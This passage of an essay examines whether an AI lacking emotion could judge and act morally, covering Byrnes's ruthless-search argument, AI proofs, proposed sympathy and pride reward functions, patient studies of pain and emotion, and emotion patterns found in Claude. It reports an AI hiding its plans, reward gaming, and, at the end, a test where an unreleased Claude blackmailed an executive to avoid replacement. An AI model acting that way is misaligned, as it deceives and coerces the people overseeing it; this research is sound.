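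Unlike the robot arm, which did not know what the researchers wanted, a superintelligence would know that people do not want it to drug them. Byrnes expects it to drug them anyway. More knowledge of ethics would not prevent this, and might make the system better at hiding its plans.

Humans also search for ways to get what they want, and most are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution gave people, such as compassion and a desire to fit in. He thinks language models are not ruthless by default either, because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people.

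Byrnes does not find this reassuring about superintelligence. Language models may go on relying mainly on imitation, in which case they will never get far beyond what people have written, and someone will eventually reach superintelligence by another method that relies on search. Otherwise, someone will modify language models to use the full power of search, and they will become ruthless too. He expects the first, but thinks the result would be equally bad either way.

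The weakest part of the argument is the step from search to ruthlessness, because how a searching system treats people depends on what it searches for. A commenter on the essay points out that such a system evaluates its own representation of the world rather than the world itself. That representation may contain learned concepts such as loyalty and keeping promises, which the system could value. But the commenter adds that a long search may find plans that score highly for loyalty without being loyal, much as the robot arm scored highly without stacking anything. Byrnes agrees that some solution probably exists, since humans are an example, though he thinks nobody has found one yet. His claim is about what will happen by default, so the outcome depends partly on how hard people try to prevent ruthlessness.

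### Systems grown from human text

Byrnes's critics think he underestimates what a language model takes from its training. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that the orthogonality thesis may be true in the abstract. But the essay calls it almost certainly wrong as a prediction about a superintelligence descended from language models, because human values would be part of the system's basic structure rather than a constraint that engineers had added. On this view, the paperclip machine is possible but very unlikely, like a person who cares only about paperclips.

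Human writing contains a great deal of moral concern, but also instructions for fraud and speeches in favour of massacres. A model that can predict all of this has learned how both kind and cruel people behave. Developers therefore have to train it further to act like the kind ones.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay, who studies how AI systems might keep learning after their initial training, gives a more careful version of the reply. The commenter suggests that this "character training" could produce something like a very good scientist or entrepreneur, who pursues ambitious goals and has moral principles. The commenter thinks the good character would more likely than not survive later training, but is less confident about superintelligence.

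Byrnes answers by imagining millions of language models left in a sealed box containing a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position went from the Stone Age to modern industry without anyone giving them training data from outside. To do the same, the models would constantly have to decide which of their new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes thinks, their errors would build up until they were producing nonsense. They would need some objective test of success, and over the centuries, what they learned by passing that test would replace everything they had learned from people, including their kindness.

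The commenter replies that the models could include their existing values in the test. People do something like this when they interpret new experiences through what they already care about, which often strengthens their values. Developers could also continue the character training throughout. This would answer Byrnes if the models judged their own conduct accurately. However, a model that had drifted slightly would check the next change against slightly different values, so it might approve a long series of small changes that it would have rejected all at once. Human societies have the same problem, though it has sometimes made them kinder.

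### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Eight months after Byrnes published his essay in February 2026, AI systems produced a result that seems to go well beyond what people had written. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition offers up to three alternatives, such as "Ann works on Monday, or Bob works on Tuesday, or Carol does not work on Friday". With *n* choices, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations to try.

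Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explain that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is that no method can do fundamentally better, in the sense that there is some fixed number *c* above zero such that every method needs time 2<sup>*cn*</sup>. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a method that refutes the hypothesis, with a proof in Lean, and Anthropic then released its own paper. OpenAI's method replaces the fixed *c* with a multiple of log log *n* / √(log *n*), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows and so eventually falls below any fixed number above zero.

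It shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant multiple ignored, it equals 4/4 = 1 for 65,536 choices, which is no better than trying every combination. For 2<sup>64</sup> choices it is 6/8 = 0.75, and it doesn't reach 0.5 until 2<sup>256</sup>. The discovery is therefore of little use for making rotas, but it overturns an assumption from which researchers had derived many other results. A system that could only repeat what experts had written would presumably still treat the hypothesis as a reasonable assumption.

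This counts against any simple claim that language models cannot get beyond their data. Byrnes makes a narrower claim. He allows that they can go one small step further, as human experts usually do, but denies that they could go on to invent one new field after another without help. Within days of the announcement, the researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions of the proof, which shows that people could understand the result. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI describes its manuscripts as a form of raw research data and says that it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them, whereas the models in Byrnes's sealed box would have to do that work themselves.

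Some other AI results also look like new uses of old tools. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI model used methods from algebraic number theory to make progress on a problem in plane geometry, contradicting the established opinion of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Those methods had been standard for decades, but the mathematicians involved had thought it far-fetched to apply them to this problem.

A proof does not show how the system that found it learned mathematics, so it is hard to say which of Byrnes's two routes led to the refutation, but the system probably used both. Suppose a proof needs fifty steps, and a system that imitates mathematicians has a one-in-a-hundred chance of proposing the right step each time. Its chance of writing the whole proof in one attempt is one in 10<sup>100</sup>. But if it can check each step before trying the next, it will need about a hundred attempts per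 step, or 5,000 in all. Imitation supplies plausible ideas, and a search that rejects the bad ones lets the system find proofs that imitation alone would almost never produce.

Anthropic's account of work on the Riemann hypothesis fits this picture. An unreleased version of Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about sixty copies, which wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. This led to a new lower bound, but not to a proof of the hypothesis.

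Real proofs do not always allow a check after every step, so the arithmetic makes the search look easier than it is. The October result still makes Byrnes's first alternative, in which language models stay close to what people have written, look less likely than it did in February. The result fits his second, in which developers add search to language models. Since his argument covers both, success in mathematics could not refute it. He is happy for ruthless systems to play chess or design computer chips, and a search for proofs may be just as harmless.

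The evidence that would count against Byrnes's view is about how models behave. He says he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no imitation of human text, and it did not turn out like a psychopath. He would probably be confused if a model's written reasoning became unrecognisable in any language and the model still behaved well. He would perhaps be confused if a model produced results that one trained only to imitate had almost no chance of reaching, say one in 10<sup>100</sup>, even with the cleverest sampling. Testing the October proof against this last criterion would therefore require comparing the system that found it with the same system before reinforcement learning.

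Predictions about the limits of AI have often been wrong. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. He did not imagine that within five years it would be finding the proofs itself. He still believes that settling whether P equals NP will take new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own.

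### Building in sympathy and pride

If evolution made people care about one another, engineers might copy the method. Byrnes develops this idea in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He imagines a future system that learns as the human brain does, through reinforcement learning, and asks which reward function its programmers should write. A reward function is the part of a program that defines success. He thinks humans have one too, and that it makes eating pleasant when they are hungry. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he places our social instincts in a part of the brain whose workings are set by genes rather than learned.

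Byrnes would give the machine two social drives. Sympathy Reward makes it rewarding to think that a friend is feeling pleasure and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it rewarding when people think well of you in particular, and in humans it develops into pride and a self-image. He would leave out their counterparts for enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights.

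Sympathy alone is not enough, because a machine with no other drive would try to maximise pleasure. It might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. It might also accept the transplant argument, since five people would live to enjoy their lives and the young man would not have to feel anything. Approval Reward is meant to prevent this. People take pride in being honest and in respecting what others want, and someone who is proud of never stealing will leave a wallet alone without calculating the consequences.

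The proposal could fail in several ways, some of which Byrnes describes. The machine might extend its sympathy to teddy bears, or fail to extend it to some people. Its wish for approval might also depend on the chance of getting caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could be certain that nobody would find out, or could alter people's brains so that they adored it. He answers that pride can work without an audience. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and those who care about the cartoon character's opinion don't try to brainwash it.

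He also worries that the desire for pleasant outcomes would gradually override the pride. A machine that wanted to respect social norms and also wanted everyone on heroin might slowly change the norms. He expects the sympathy to work at some strength between too strong, where it overwhelms everything else, and extremely weak, where it has no effect. He does not know what that strength is, and a middle setting might fail in both ways.

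Byrnes would prefer a machine that is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would dislike confusion so much that it took pride in working out the truth and telling people, even when they did not want to hear it. He thinks this is more promising than rewarding the machine directly for human approval, which could teach it to flatter. He expects even this plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

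If the plan did work, Dung's argument about goals would give us a reason to expect the machine to stay good. A machine that cared about people would have no reason, given its own goals, to stop caring about them, just as the paperclip machine has no reason to give up paperclips. Stewart, who fears that a machine could discard its ethics in a single processing cycle, overlooks this. The machine could do so, but it would not want to unless it made a mistake or its concern for people had been shallow from the start.

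It is less clear whether the machine would have to feel anything. In a program, a reward is a number that makes some actions more likely in future, and it can have that effect without the program feeling pain. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents fed their partners once the partners' hunger counted as partly their own, which can be explained without supposing that the agents felt hungry.

Byrnes's drives require more than that. To respond to a patient's grief, the machine has to recognise it, and he thinks people recognise grief partly by briefly simulating what the other person feels. He suspects that leaving out any major emotion could disrupt the simulation, so the machine might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. He is also unsure whether a machine needs human-like emotions of its own before its dislike of confusion can become pride in honesty. Researchers have already found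 representations of emotions in Claude, so engineers might not have to start from nothing.

These requirements all concern what the states do, so functional emotions would meet them. A philosophical zombie could have Byrnes's drives, since it functions exactly as we do, but a Vulcan largely could not. If Byrnes is right about how people come to care, a machine built on his plan would need something that works like emotion, whether or not it felt anything. Véliz would say that a machine that felt nothing still did not value its patients. But it would still try to help them, contrary to the claim that it would have no motive to.

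Some philosophers think that any system with the right functions would also have the feelings that go with them. In that case, engineers could not give a hospital system Sympathy Reward without making it suffer whenever it thought about a patient in pain, and a large hospital always has patients in pain.

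## Whether people who lack pain or emotion judge morally as others do

A few people have never felt physical pain, and others have lost some emotions through brain damage or have always felt them less than most people do. If moral judgement depends on feeling, these people should judge differently from everyone else, and the differences should match what they lack. Because all of them are conscious, have other feelings and will die, they cannot show how a being that felt nothing or had nothing at stake would judge. But they do provide evidence about whether such a being would lack knowledge, moral judgement or motive.

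### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can injure themselves badly without noticing. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, quotes a report of a woman who often smelled her own flesh burning before she realised she was hurt. Paul, who appears in Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, remembers breaking his own fingers as a child because his parents wouldn't let him have crisps before dinner. He says he finds it hard to show empathy to someone in pain, which fits Véliz's claim that only those who have felt pain understand what it means to inflict it.

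The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested people with congenital insensitivity to pain in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients rated the pain in verbal descriptions about the same as other people did, and were about as likely to infer pain from a facial expression. But when they watched videos of people getting hurt, with no visible or audible reaction from the victim, they rated the pain significantly lower and felt less distress. Their ratings also varied more than other people's did.

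This somewhat supports the charge that a machine without feelings would lack knowledge. A nurse who made the same mistake might fully agree that she ought to relieve pain and still give too little morphine to a patient who lay still. However, the patients who made this mistake did know how much such injuries hurt when someone described them. They may instead have lacked the habit of applying that knowledge to what they saw on the screen, and a machine could be better at this than they were.

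The patients' ratings of other people's pain depended strongly on their emotional empathy, but the comparison group's did not. Danziger's team concluded that someone who has never felt pain may greatly underestimate it in others unless they have enough empathy to compensate. So the patients who did well seem to have relied on empathy in place of felt pain, and a Vulcan would have neither.

The team later scanned the brains of thirteen patients and thirteen other people while they looked at injuries, such as a finger caught in a pair of shears, and at faces twisted in pain (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*). The anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two brain areas that researchers associate with feeling pain, responded in both groups. Danziger says in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* that his team had expected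 a huge difference and saw the opposite.

Danziger proposes that these areas respond to how upsetting a sight is and not to pain as such. They are also active during grief and social exclusion, which the patients had presumably experienced and may have drawn on. The more empathic patients had more activity in areas near the middle of the brain that people use to take someone else's perspective. The comparison group showed no such link, and Danziger says that for the patients, empathy with pain is "far from automatic".

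Newton (2013), in *Walking a fine line*, infers that doctors should be able to empathise with pains they have never had. The scans are evidence against the claim that people must have felt physical pain to respond to it in others, but like Semler's examples, they involve only people who have suffered in some way.

### Numbing the observer

If people use their own capacity for pain to respond to other people's pain, numbing someone should weaken that person's response. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, tested this with twenty healthy people, three of whom they excluded because of poor scans. An anaesthetist used hypnosis to make each person's right hand less sensitive, which raised the temperature at which they reported pain by 1.3 degrees on average. The participants also looked at photographs of hands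 in surgery, only some of which showed painful situations. Without hypnosis, the painful photographs produced more activity than the others in brain areas that respond to pain. When the participants were hypnotised, the researchers found no significant difference in those areas.

Braboszcz and colleagues suggest that people born without pain may reach a similar response through deliberate perspective-taking. If so, the two studies are compatible. Most people would respond to someone else's injury partly through their own pain system, but someone without a working one could learn to respond without it.

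The evidence from numbing is mixed. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* describes an experiment in which 45 people had a fake painkilling gel on their right hand. The researchers predicted that people would empathise less with injured right hands than with injured left hands, but found no such difference in what people reported or in their brain activity. This doesn't rule out a general loss of empathy that affects both hands equally. Neither experiment tested moral judgement, and the people under hypnosis only had to press a button whenever they saw a left hand. Surgeons' brains may respond very little to an incision even though the surgeons still know that they need the patient's consent.

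Some people who feel pain without minding it have pain asymbolia, a rare result of damage to part of the insula. Gerrans describes a group of six such patients, none of whom tried to get away from painful stimuli. Five did not react to verbal threats either. It would be useful to know whether such patients think it less wrong to hurt others. If they did, that would suggest we learn what we do from pain by disliking it and not from the sensation alone. But they minded pain before their brain damage and may remember what that was like.

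### Good reasoning and bad decisions

Hume's theory is about approval and disapproval, so emotional loss tests it more directly than insensitivity to pain. The best-known case is a patient whom Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot was a successful businessman until surgeons removed a brain tumour and the tissue it had damaged in his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. His intelligence remained well above average. He could list ways of handling a social problem, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas as well as other adults. But after the operation he lost his job, went bankrupt in a venture his friends had warned him against, and divorced twice. He told Damasio about all this with no sign of distress.

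After producing many good options in one test, Elliot remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio thinks emotions normally mark some options as bad before we have thought them through, so we don't have to weigh every one. His case better supports the charge that a mind without emotion would lack motive than the charge that it would lack knowledge, since Elliot could say what was sensible but failed to do it.

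Elliot's problem may be specific to the human brain. An adult who loses the emotions that used to guide his choices has no other system to replace them. A chess program chooses moves without gut feelings because its programmers gave it another way to rank them. Elliot's case therefore shows that people rely on emotion to make decisions, but not that every decision-maker must.

### The footbridge

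Researchers have mostly tested moral judgement with variations on Thomson's trolley case. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off a bridge into its path. As in the original case, one person dies and five live, but many people who would throw the switch would not push the man. Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, asked 331 Italian speakers to rate the push from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7, and to do the same for diverting poisonous fumes from a hospital room with five patients to a room with one. The average rating was 2.5 for the push and 4.6 for diverting the fumes.

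The psychologist Joshua Greene explains this with the dual-process account of moral judgement. The thought of pushing someone to his death causes a fast emotional reaction against it, while slower reasoning about the number of lives saved favours it. The thought of throwing a switch causes a weaker reaction, so people usually follow the reasoning. Psychologists call the answer that saves more lives "utilitarian" and the refusal "deontological". If Greene is right, people with damaged emotions should give utilitarian answers more often.

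In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested the moral judgments of six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The thirteen most difficult scenarios involved harming someone directly, usually to save others. In one, an explosion has left a submarine short of oxygen, and the captain can save the crew only by shooting an injured sailor who will die anyway. The patients approved of the harm in 70.5% of these scenarios, significantly more than healthy people did in the same study.

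The patients did not generally approve of harming people. In another scenario, a driver finds a hiker bleeding by the road and considers leaving him there because his blood would ruin the leather seats. Like healthy people, the patients typically rejected such actions. Losing part of their emotional reactions changed their judgments mainly when there were serious arguments on both sides.

It is also hard to say whether the change made their verdicts worse. An act utilitarian such as Singer would say the captain ought to shoot the sailor, and that squeamishness keeps healthy people from seeing this. A Kantian might say the patients had lost their respect for the sailor's life. The experiment can show that emotion affects people's answers, but we would already have to know the right answer to tell whether emotion leads people towards it or away from it.

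### The opposite result

In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues gave nearly the same scenarios to five men with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory and for picturing scenes. The men could reason normally and follow the stories. They approved of 33.8% of the thirteen difficult sacrifices, while eleven healthy men approved of 65.0%.

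The healthy men said they felt horror at the killing, pictured the scene vividly and then thought about the benefits of saving more people. Several worked out rules, such as allowing the sacrifice of a soldier who was already dying. The patients said they had mostly gone by gut feeling, and they tended not to picture the difficult scenes. McCormick and colleagues think the patients' aversion to harming anyone became overwhelming because they couldn't imagine the consequences well.

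The patients' skin conductance, a measure of sweating and therefore of emotional arousal, was higher than the healthy men's. But it was also higher when they read about a farm worker choosing which field of turnips to harvest, so it isn't clear that unusual arousal about killing explains their answers. The two kinds of patient also differ in more than emotion. People with prefrontal damage can also have trouble imagining scenes, as McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*.

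The healthy men in McCormick's study approved of 65.0% of the scenarios and Koenigs's patients approved of 70.5%, a difference of less than one scenario in thirteen. This is a problem for Koenigs's earlier study, though the comparison is rough because half of Koenigs's patients were women. If two groups of healthy people can differ so much, six patients, whose answers also varied widely, are too few to show precisely how much emotional damage changes moral judgement.

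The hippocampal patients had strong feelings and applied them without much thought about what would happen next. Their case suggests a less common worry about machines, which is that a hospital system with a similar aversion to harm but poor foresight might refuse a life-saving amputation.

### What a sacrificial answer measures

Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that these experiments cannot support the dual-process account, because researchers assume the account is true when they label the answers. The researchers treat everyone who would push the man as having reasoned about consequences, and everyone who would not as having reacted to a rule or a feeling. If half the participants would throw the switch and half would not, perhaps half reasoned and half reacted, but the result would look the same if everyone had answered at random.

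Quinlan and Cohen also discuss the argument over Koenigs's patients. Greene had linked utilitarian reasoning to a region at the front of the brain. Critics pointed out that the patients' damage included this region, so on Greene's account they should have given fewer utilitarian answers. Greene replied that the damage had removed the emotional reaction, which left nothing for that region to override, and that the reasoning took place in another region that was still intact. Quinlan and Cohen object that nobody can refute an account if its supporters adjust it this way after each result.

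Greene's reply might still be correct, since scientists often learn something by revising a theory. But the revised theory needs a new test that it could fail, and the behavior of a machine without emotions would not provide one. If such a machine pushed the man, we would learn about its goals, not about how the human brain divides its work.

A utilitarian cares equally about everyone and would make large sacrifices for distant strangers. In four studies published in 2015, Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people who approved of sacrificing one person to save several were not especially likely to think this way. They gave less money to charity, identified less with humanity as a whole, were more tolerant of dishonest business practices and had more psychopathic traits.

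Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain in *Beyond Trolleyology* that someone may push the man in the footbridge dilemma because she cares a great deal about the five, or because she cares very little about killing. That dilemma cannot distinguish these motives, so they use a set of dilemmas that vary the size of the benefits and whether a moral norm forbids or requires the action. From each person's answers they estimate three probabilities. *C* is the probability that the consequences decide the answer. *N* is the probability that a moral norm decides it if the consequences do not. *I* is the probability that the person does nothing if neither decides it.

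For a forbidden action with large benefits, like pushing the man, the probability of acting is

*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

Suppose Nora has *C* = 0.4 and *N* = 1. She pushes the man when she decides by consequences and otherwise obeys the norm against killing, so her probability of pushing him is 0.4. Carl ignores consequences (*C* = 0) and rarely thinks about norms (*N* = 0.2). In the remaining 80% of cases he pushes the man half the time (*I* = 0.5), so his probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose instead that pushing the man would only save the five from stomach cramps. The consequences no longer favour pushing, so the first *C* drops out of the formula. Nora's probability falls to 0, while Carl's stays at 0.4.

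Quinlan and Cohen think this model has a similar fault, because it assumes that anyone who considers the consequences will choose what the researchers expect and never make a mistake. The example still shows why a hospital system that agreed to kill the young man for his organs would not prove that it had impartial concern for the patients. The system might be like Nora or like Carl, and its designers would have to vary the benefits to find out which.

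### Whether psychopaths know that it is wrong

Psychopaths have little empathy, guilt or remorse, and often lie to people and exploit them. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether ten psychopaths and ten other offenders could tell moral rules from conventions. In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2013) explains that children can do this from the age of three, as in Semler's example of hitting and pyjamas. Blair's psychopaths did not reliably make the distinction. He concluded that because they did not respond to other people's distress, they saw no special reason to avoid causing it.

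Blair's study of psychopaths was the best evidence for the claim that a being without the right feelings would not make real moral judgements. But the psychopaths tended to say that breaking any rule was wrong, even with permission. Blair had expected the opposite mistake, that they would say hitting someone was fine if an authority allowed it. He suggested that they were trying to look reformed so that they would be released sooner. Levy notes that one could also take the answers at face value and conclude that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

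Later studies only partly replicated Blair's result. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 offenders a list of acts and told them that exactly half were wrong regardless of the rules, so they had nothing to gain by condemning everything. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the rest, and Aharoni's team concluded that these offenders' moral knowledge was intact.

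Levy disagrees, because the offenders had to say what normal people would think. An anthropologist can do that without sharing a society's morality. Levy points out that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the offenders' answers, and that those with the flattest emotions did somewhat worse. He thinks psychopaths can learn which acts people call wrong without believing the acts are wrong. A superintelligence would presumably get a perfect score on this test, but Levy's objection would apply to it too.

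Maaike Cima and colleagues drew a different conclusion in their 2010 paper "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care". They gave moral dilemmas to fourteen psychopathic offenders, to other offenders and to healthy people. All three groups showed the same pattern of answers, and all judged it worse to harm someone by direct contact than from a distance. Cima's team inferred that normal moral judgement does not require normal emotions. On their account, a psychopath is much like the amoralist, and his case supports only the charge that a superintelligence without emotion would lack the motive to act morally.

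Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found something similar in people who were not offenders. They asked 102 French students whether a sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it. In one dilemma, a student could divert deadly fumes from 53 hospital patients to a room where one patient was sleeping. A ten-point increase on a scale of callous and manipulative traits raised the odds of saying "I would do it" by about half, but had no significant effect on whether students called the act acceptable.

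Tassy and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed, since some asked what was right and others asked what people would do. However, they analysed the two questions separately, and finding an effect for only one does not show that the effects differ. People also may not do what they say they would do in an imaginary hospital.

Psychopathy is only weakly linked to moral judgement. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, covering 23 studies and more than 4,000 people, found a correlation of about 0.16 between psychopathic traits and answers to moral dilemmas, and about 0.10 between those traits and less developed moral reasoning. A correlation of 0.16 means that differences in psychopathic traits account for less than 3% of the differences in people's answers. Unusual answers to moral questions are not the main explanation for psychopaths' crimes.

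Levy also offers an argument that does not depend on these tests. He thinks psychopaths have trouble with mental time travel, the ability to remember and anticipate their lives from the inside. As a result, he argues, they cannot fully grasp what it is to be a person with a past and a future, and so cannot intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer. People with hippocampal damage also have severe trouble with mental time travel, yet McCormick's patients were unusually unwilling to harm anyone. This doesn't refute Levy, because the patients had decades of ordinary life to learn what a person is before they fell ill, but it does show that people can have this trouble without being callous.

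### Judging fear by one's own

The evidence that psychopaths lack moral knowledge is stronger for judgments about causing fear. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, point out that most moral dilemmas are about injury and death, which everybody knows are forbidden. But psychopathy mainly affects how people respond to fear. Cardinale and Marsh quote a sex offender who knew his victims were frightened but did not really understand it: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

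In their first study, forty people without any diagnosis rated how acceptable it would be to make various remarks to someone, including threats such as "You better watch your back". Those with more psychopathic traits found the threats more acceptable (a correlation of 0.35), but their traits were not significantly related to how much they thought harm mattered morally. They were also less likely to say that the threats would frighten them, which statistically explained part of the link between their traits and finding threats acceptable.

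That study measured fear and harm with different questionnaires, so Cardinale and Marsh wrote eight scenarios in four versions each. The versions differed only in whether the victim was frightened, physically hurt, both or neither. Again, psychopathic traits affected judgements about causing fear much more than judgements about causing injury. People who thought it more acceptable to frighten others were also more likely to use aggression to get what they wanted.

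This pattern is close to what Véliz would predict. People who feel little fear seem to judge other people's fear by their own and conclude that causing it is not very wrong. The samples were small and consisted mostly of students, but chance is a less likely explanation because the finding is more specific than a general claim that psychopaths are bad at morality.

A machine would not necessarily make the same mistake. The offender had only a little experience of fear, which was misleading, and he trusted it over what his victims' behaviour showed. A machine that had never been frightened would have no such experience to generalise from. If it relied on what people say about fear, it might rate fear more accurately than he did.

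### Alexithymia and autism

People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their emotions. They may know that they are upset but not whether they are angry or sad, and many seem to feel less than other people do. Patil and Silani measured this trait in their 331 participants with a questionnaire. Each extra point on it multiplied the odds of rating the footbridge push as more appropriate by 1.025, so a twenty-point difference multiplied them by about 1.6. The trait had no clear effect on ratings of diverting the fumes.

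The difference seemed to come partly from empathic concern, or warmth and compassion for others. People with less of it were more willing to push the man, but skill at taking other people's perspectives had no effect. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, seeing that a partner was hungry did not make an agent share its food. Both results suggest that cognitive empathy, which a machine could plausibly have without feeling anything, does not by itself make anyone reluctant to do harm.

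The effect was small, though, and Patil and Silani used only one dilemma of each kind. They also cannot rule out other explanations. For example, people who are confused by their emotions may habitually suppress them, in which case they felt reluctant to push but overrode the feeling.

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argues that a concern to act on reasons, rather than empathy, makes someone a moral agent, as Kant thought. She observes that psychopaths and autistic people are both said to lack empathy, so both groups should be indifferent to right and wrong if empathy were the source of moral concern. But many autistic people are deeply conscientious. They may work out explicit rules for treating others well, and they are often distressed to learn that they have hurt someone. Kennett concludes that psychopaths lack the concern to act on reasons.

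Semler's example of someone who cannot read faces fits Kennett's view. Suppose he is an autistic man who has called a colleague's presentation dull. When a friend tells him the colleague is close to tears, he is horrified and apologises, because he believes people should not hurt each other for no reason. On Kennett's view, he acts morally because he believes he should act on good reasons, and a machine without feelings might be committed to acting on reasons too.

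Elisa Aaltola replied in *Affective Empathy as Core Moral Agency* (2014) that Kennett treats two kinds of empathy as one. Autistic people often have trouble with cognitive empathy, so the man in Kennett's example cannot tell from his colleague's face that she is upset. But once he knows, he feels bad for her, which is affective empathy. Psychopaths can be very good at working out what people feel but are not moved by it. If Aaltola is right, affective empathy separates the two groups at least as well as a concern for reasons does, and Kennett's example supports Hume's side.

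Aaltola's reply is persuasive about the cases Kennett relies on. It also fits a 2010 study by Geoffrey Bird and colleagues, which found that people's brain responses to someone else's pain depended on how alexithymic they were, not on whether they were autistic. But the reply does not show that a concern for reasons could never be enough. Testing that would require people who had such a concern but no affective empathy at all. Even then, a follower of Hume could argue that wanting to act on good reasons is itself a calm passion.

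### Learning right from wrong

Almost everyone in these studies learned morality in the usual way. Elliot had normal emotions for more than thirty years before his operation, so his good performance on moral tests may have depended on what he learned during that time.

In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared people who had damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as adults with people who had damaged it while growing up. Those with early damage were more likely to approve of breaking rules or hurting someone for their own benefit, while those with adult damage rejected such acts, as healthy people do. Emotion may therefore matter more for acquiring ordinary moral judgement than for using it afterwards. That would explain why Koenigs's patients still condemned the driver who cared more about his seats than about the hiker.

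This is good evidence that human children need emotions to learn that other people matter. As Semler argued against Rodogno, another kind of being might learn it differently. The people with early damage also kept the desires that morality has to restrain, such as those for money, comfort and revenge, but they seem to have lacked the concern for others that normally develops alongside them. A machine without feelings would lack the greed as well as the concern, and no human patient has ever lacked both.

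Even the people who had never felt pain grew up with parents who winced at their injuries and told them to be careful. They could rate a described injury correctly because people who did feel pain had shown or told them how much it hurts. A machine trained on human writing would also learn from people who feel pain, but no study of patients can show how someone would judge if they lacked both the feelings and any testimony from people who have them.

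## Whether present AI systems lack emotion in the sense that matters

Language models have learned from more testimony about pain, grief and guilt than anyone could read in a lifetime, but nobody has shown that they feel any of it. Researchers have, however, found patterns of activity inside these systems that influence behaviour somewhat as emotions influence ours, so they may not be examples of reason without emotion. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* outlines a theory on which AI moral advisers give "emotionally detached" evaluations, free of human prejudice. If present systems fitted that description, their answers to moral questions would show how a being without emotion judges right and wrong.

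### Emotion concepts inside Claude

A language model contains many artificial neurons, whose activity changes as the model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how the company's researchers looked for emotions in the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and asked the model to write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activity and identified a characteristic pattern for each emotion.

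In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) uses a similar method on smaller models and explains the arithmetic. The pattern for an emotion is the average activity during text about that emotion, minus the average activity during neutral text. Suppose a model had only three neurons, with average activity of (2, 5, 1) in frightening stories and (2, 1, 3) in neutral ones. The pattern for "afraid" would be (0, 4, −2). Researchers can measure how strongly this pattern is present at any moment. They can also "steer" the model by adding some of the pattern to its activity, or subtracting some, while it works.

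A pattern that merely picked out emotional words would not be much like an emotion. To rule this out, Anthropic used messages in which a user said how much Tylenol they had taken and asked for advice, and varied only the dose. As the dose became life-threatening, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger just before the model replied, and the "calm" pattern grew weaker.

The patterns also predicted what the model preferred to do. The researchers offered it pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people of their savings. The model tended to choose activities that activated the patterns for pleasant emotions. When the researchers strengthened one of those patterns while the model was reading about an activity, it became more likely to choose that activity. This influence is a little like the guidance that Damasio thinks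 Elliot lost.

### Blackmail and cheating

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The released version rarely does so.

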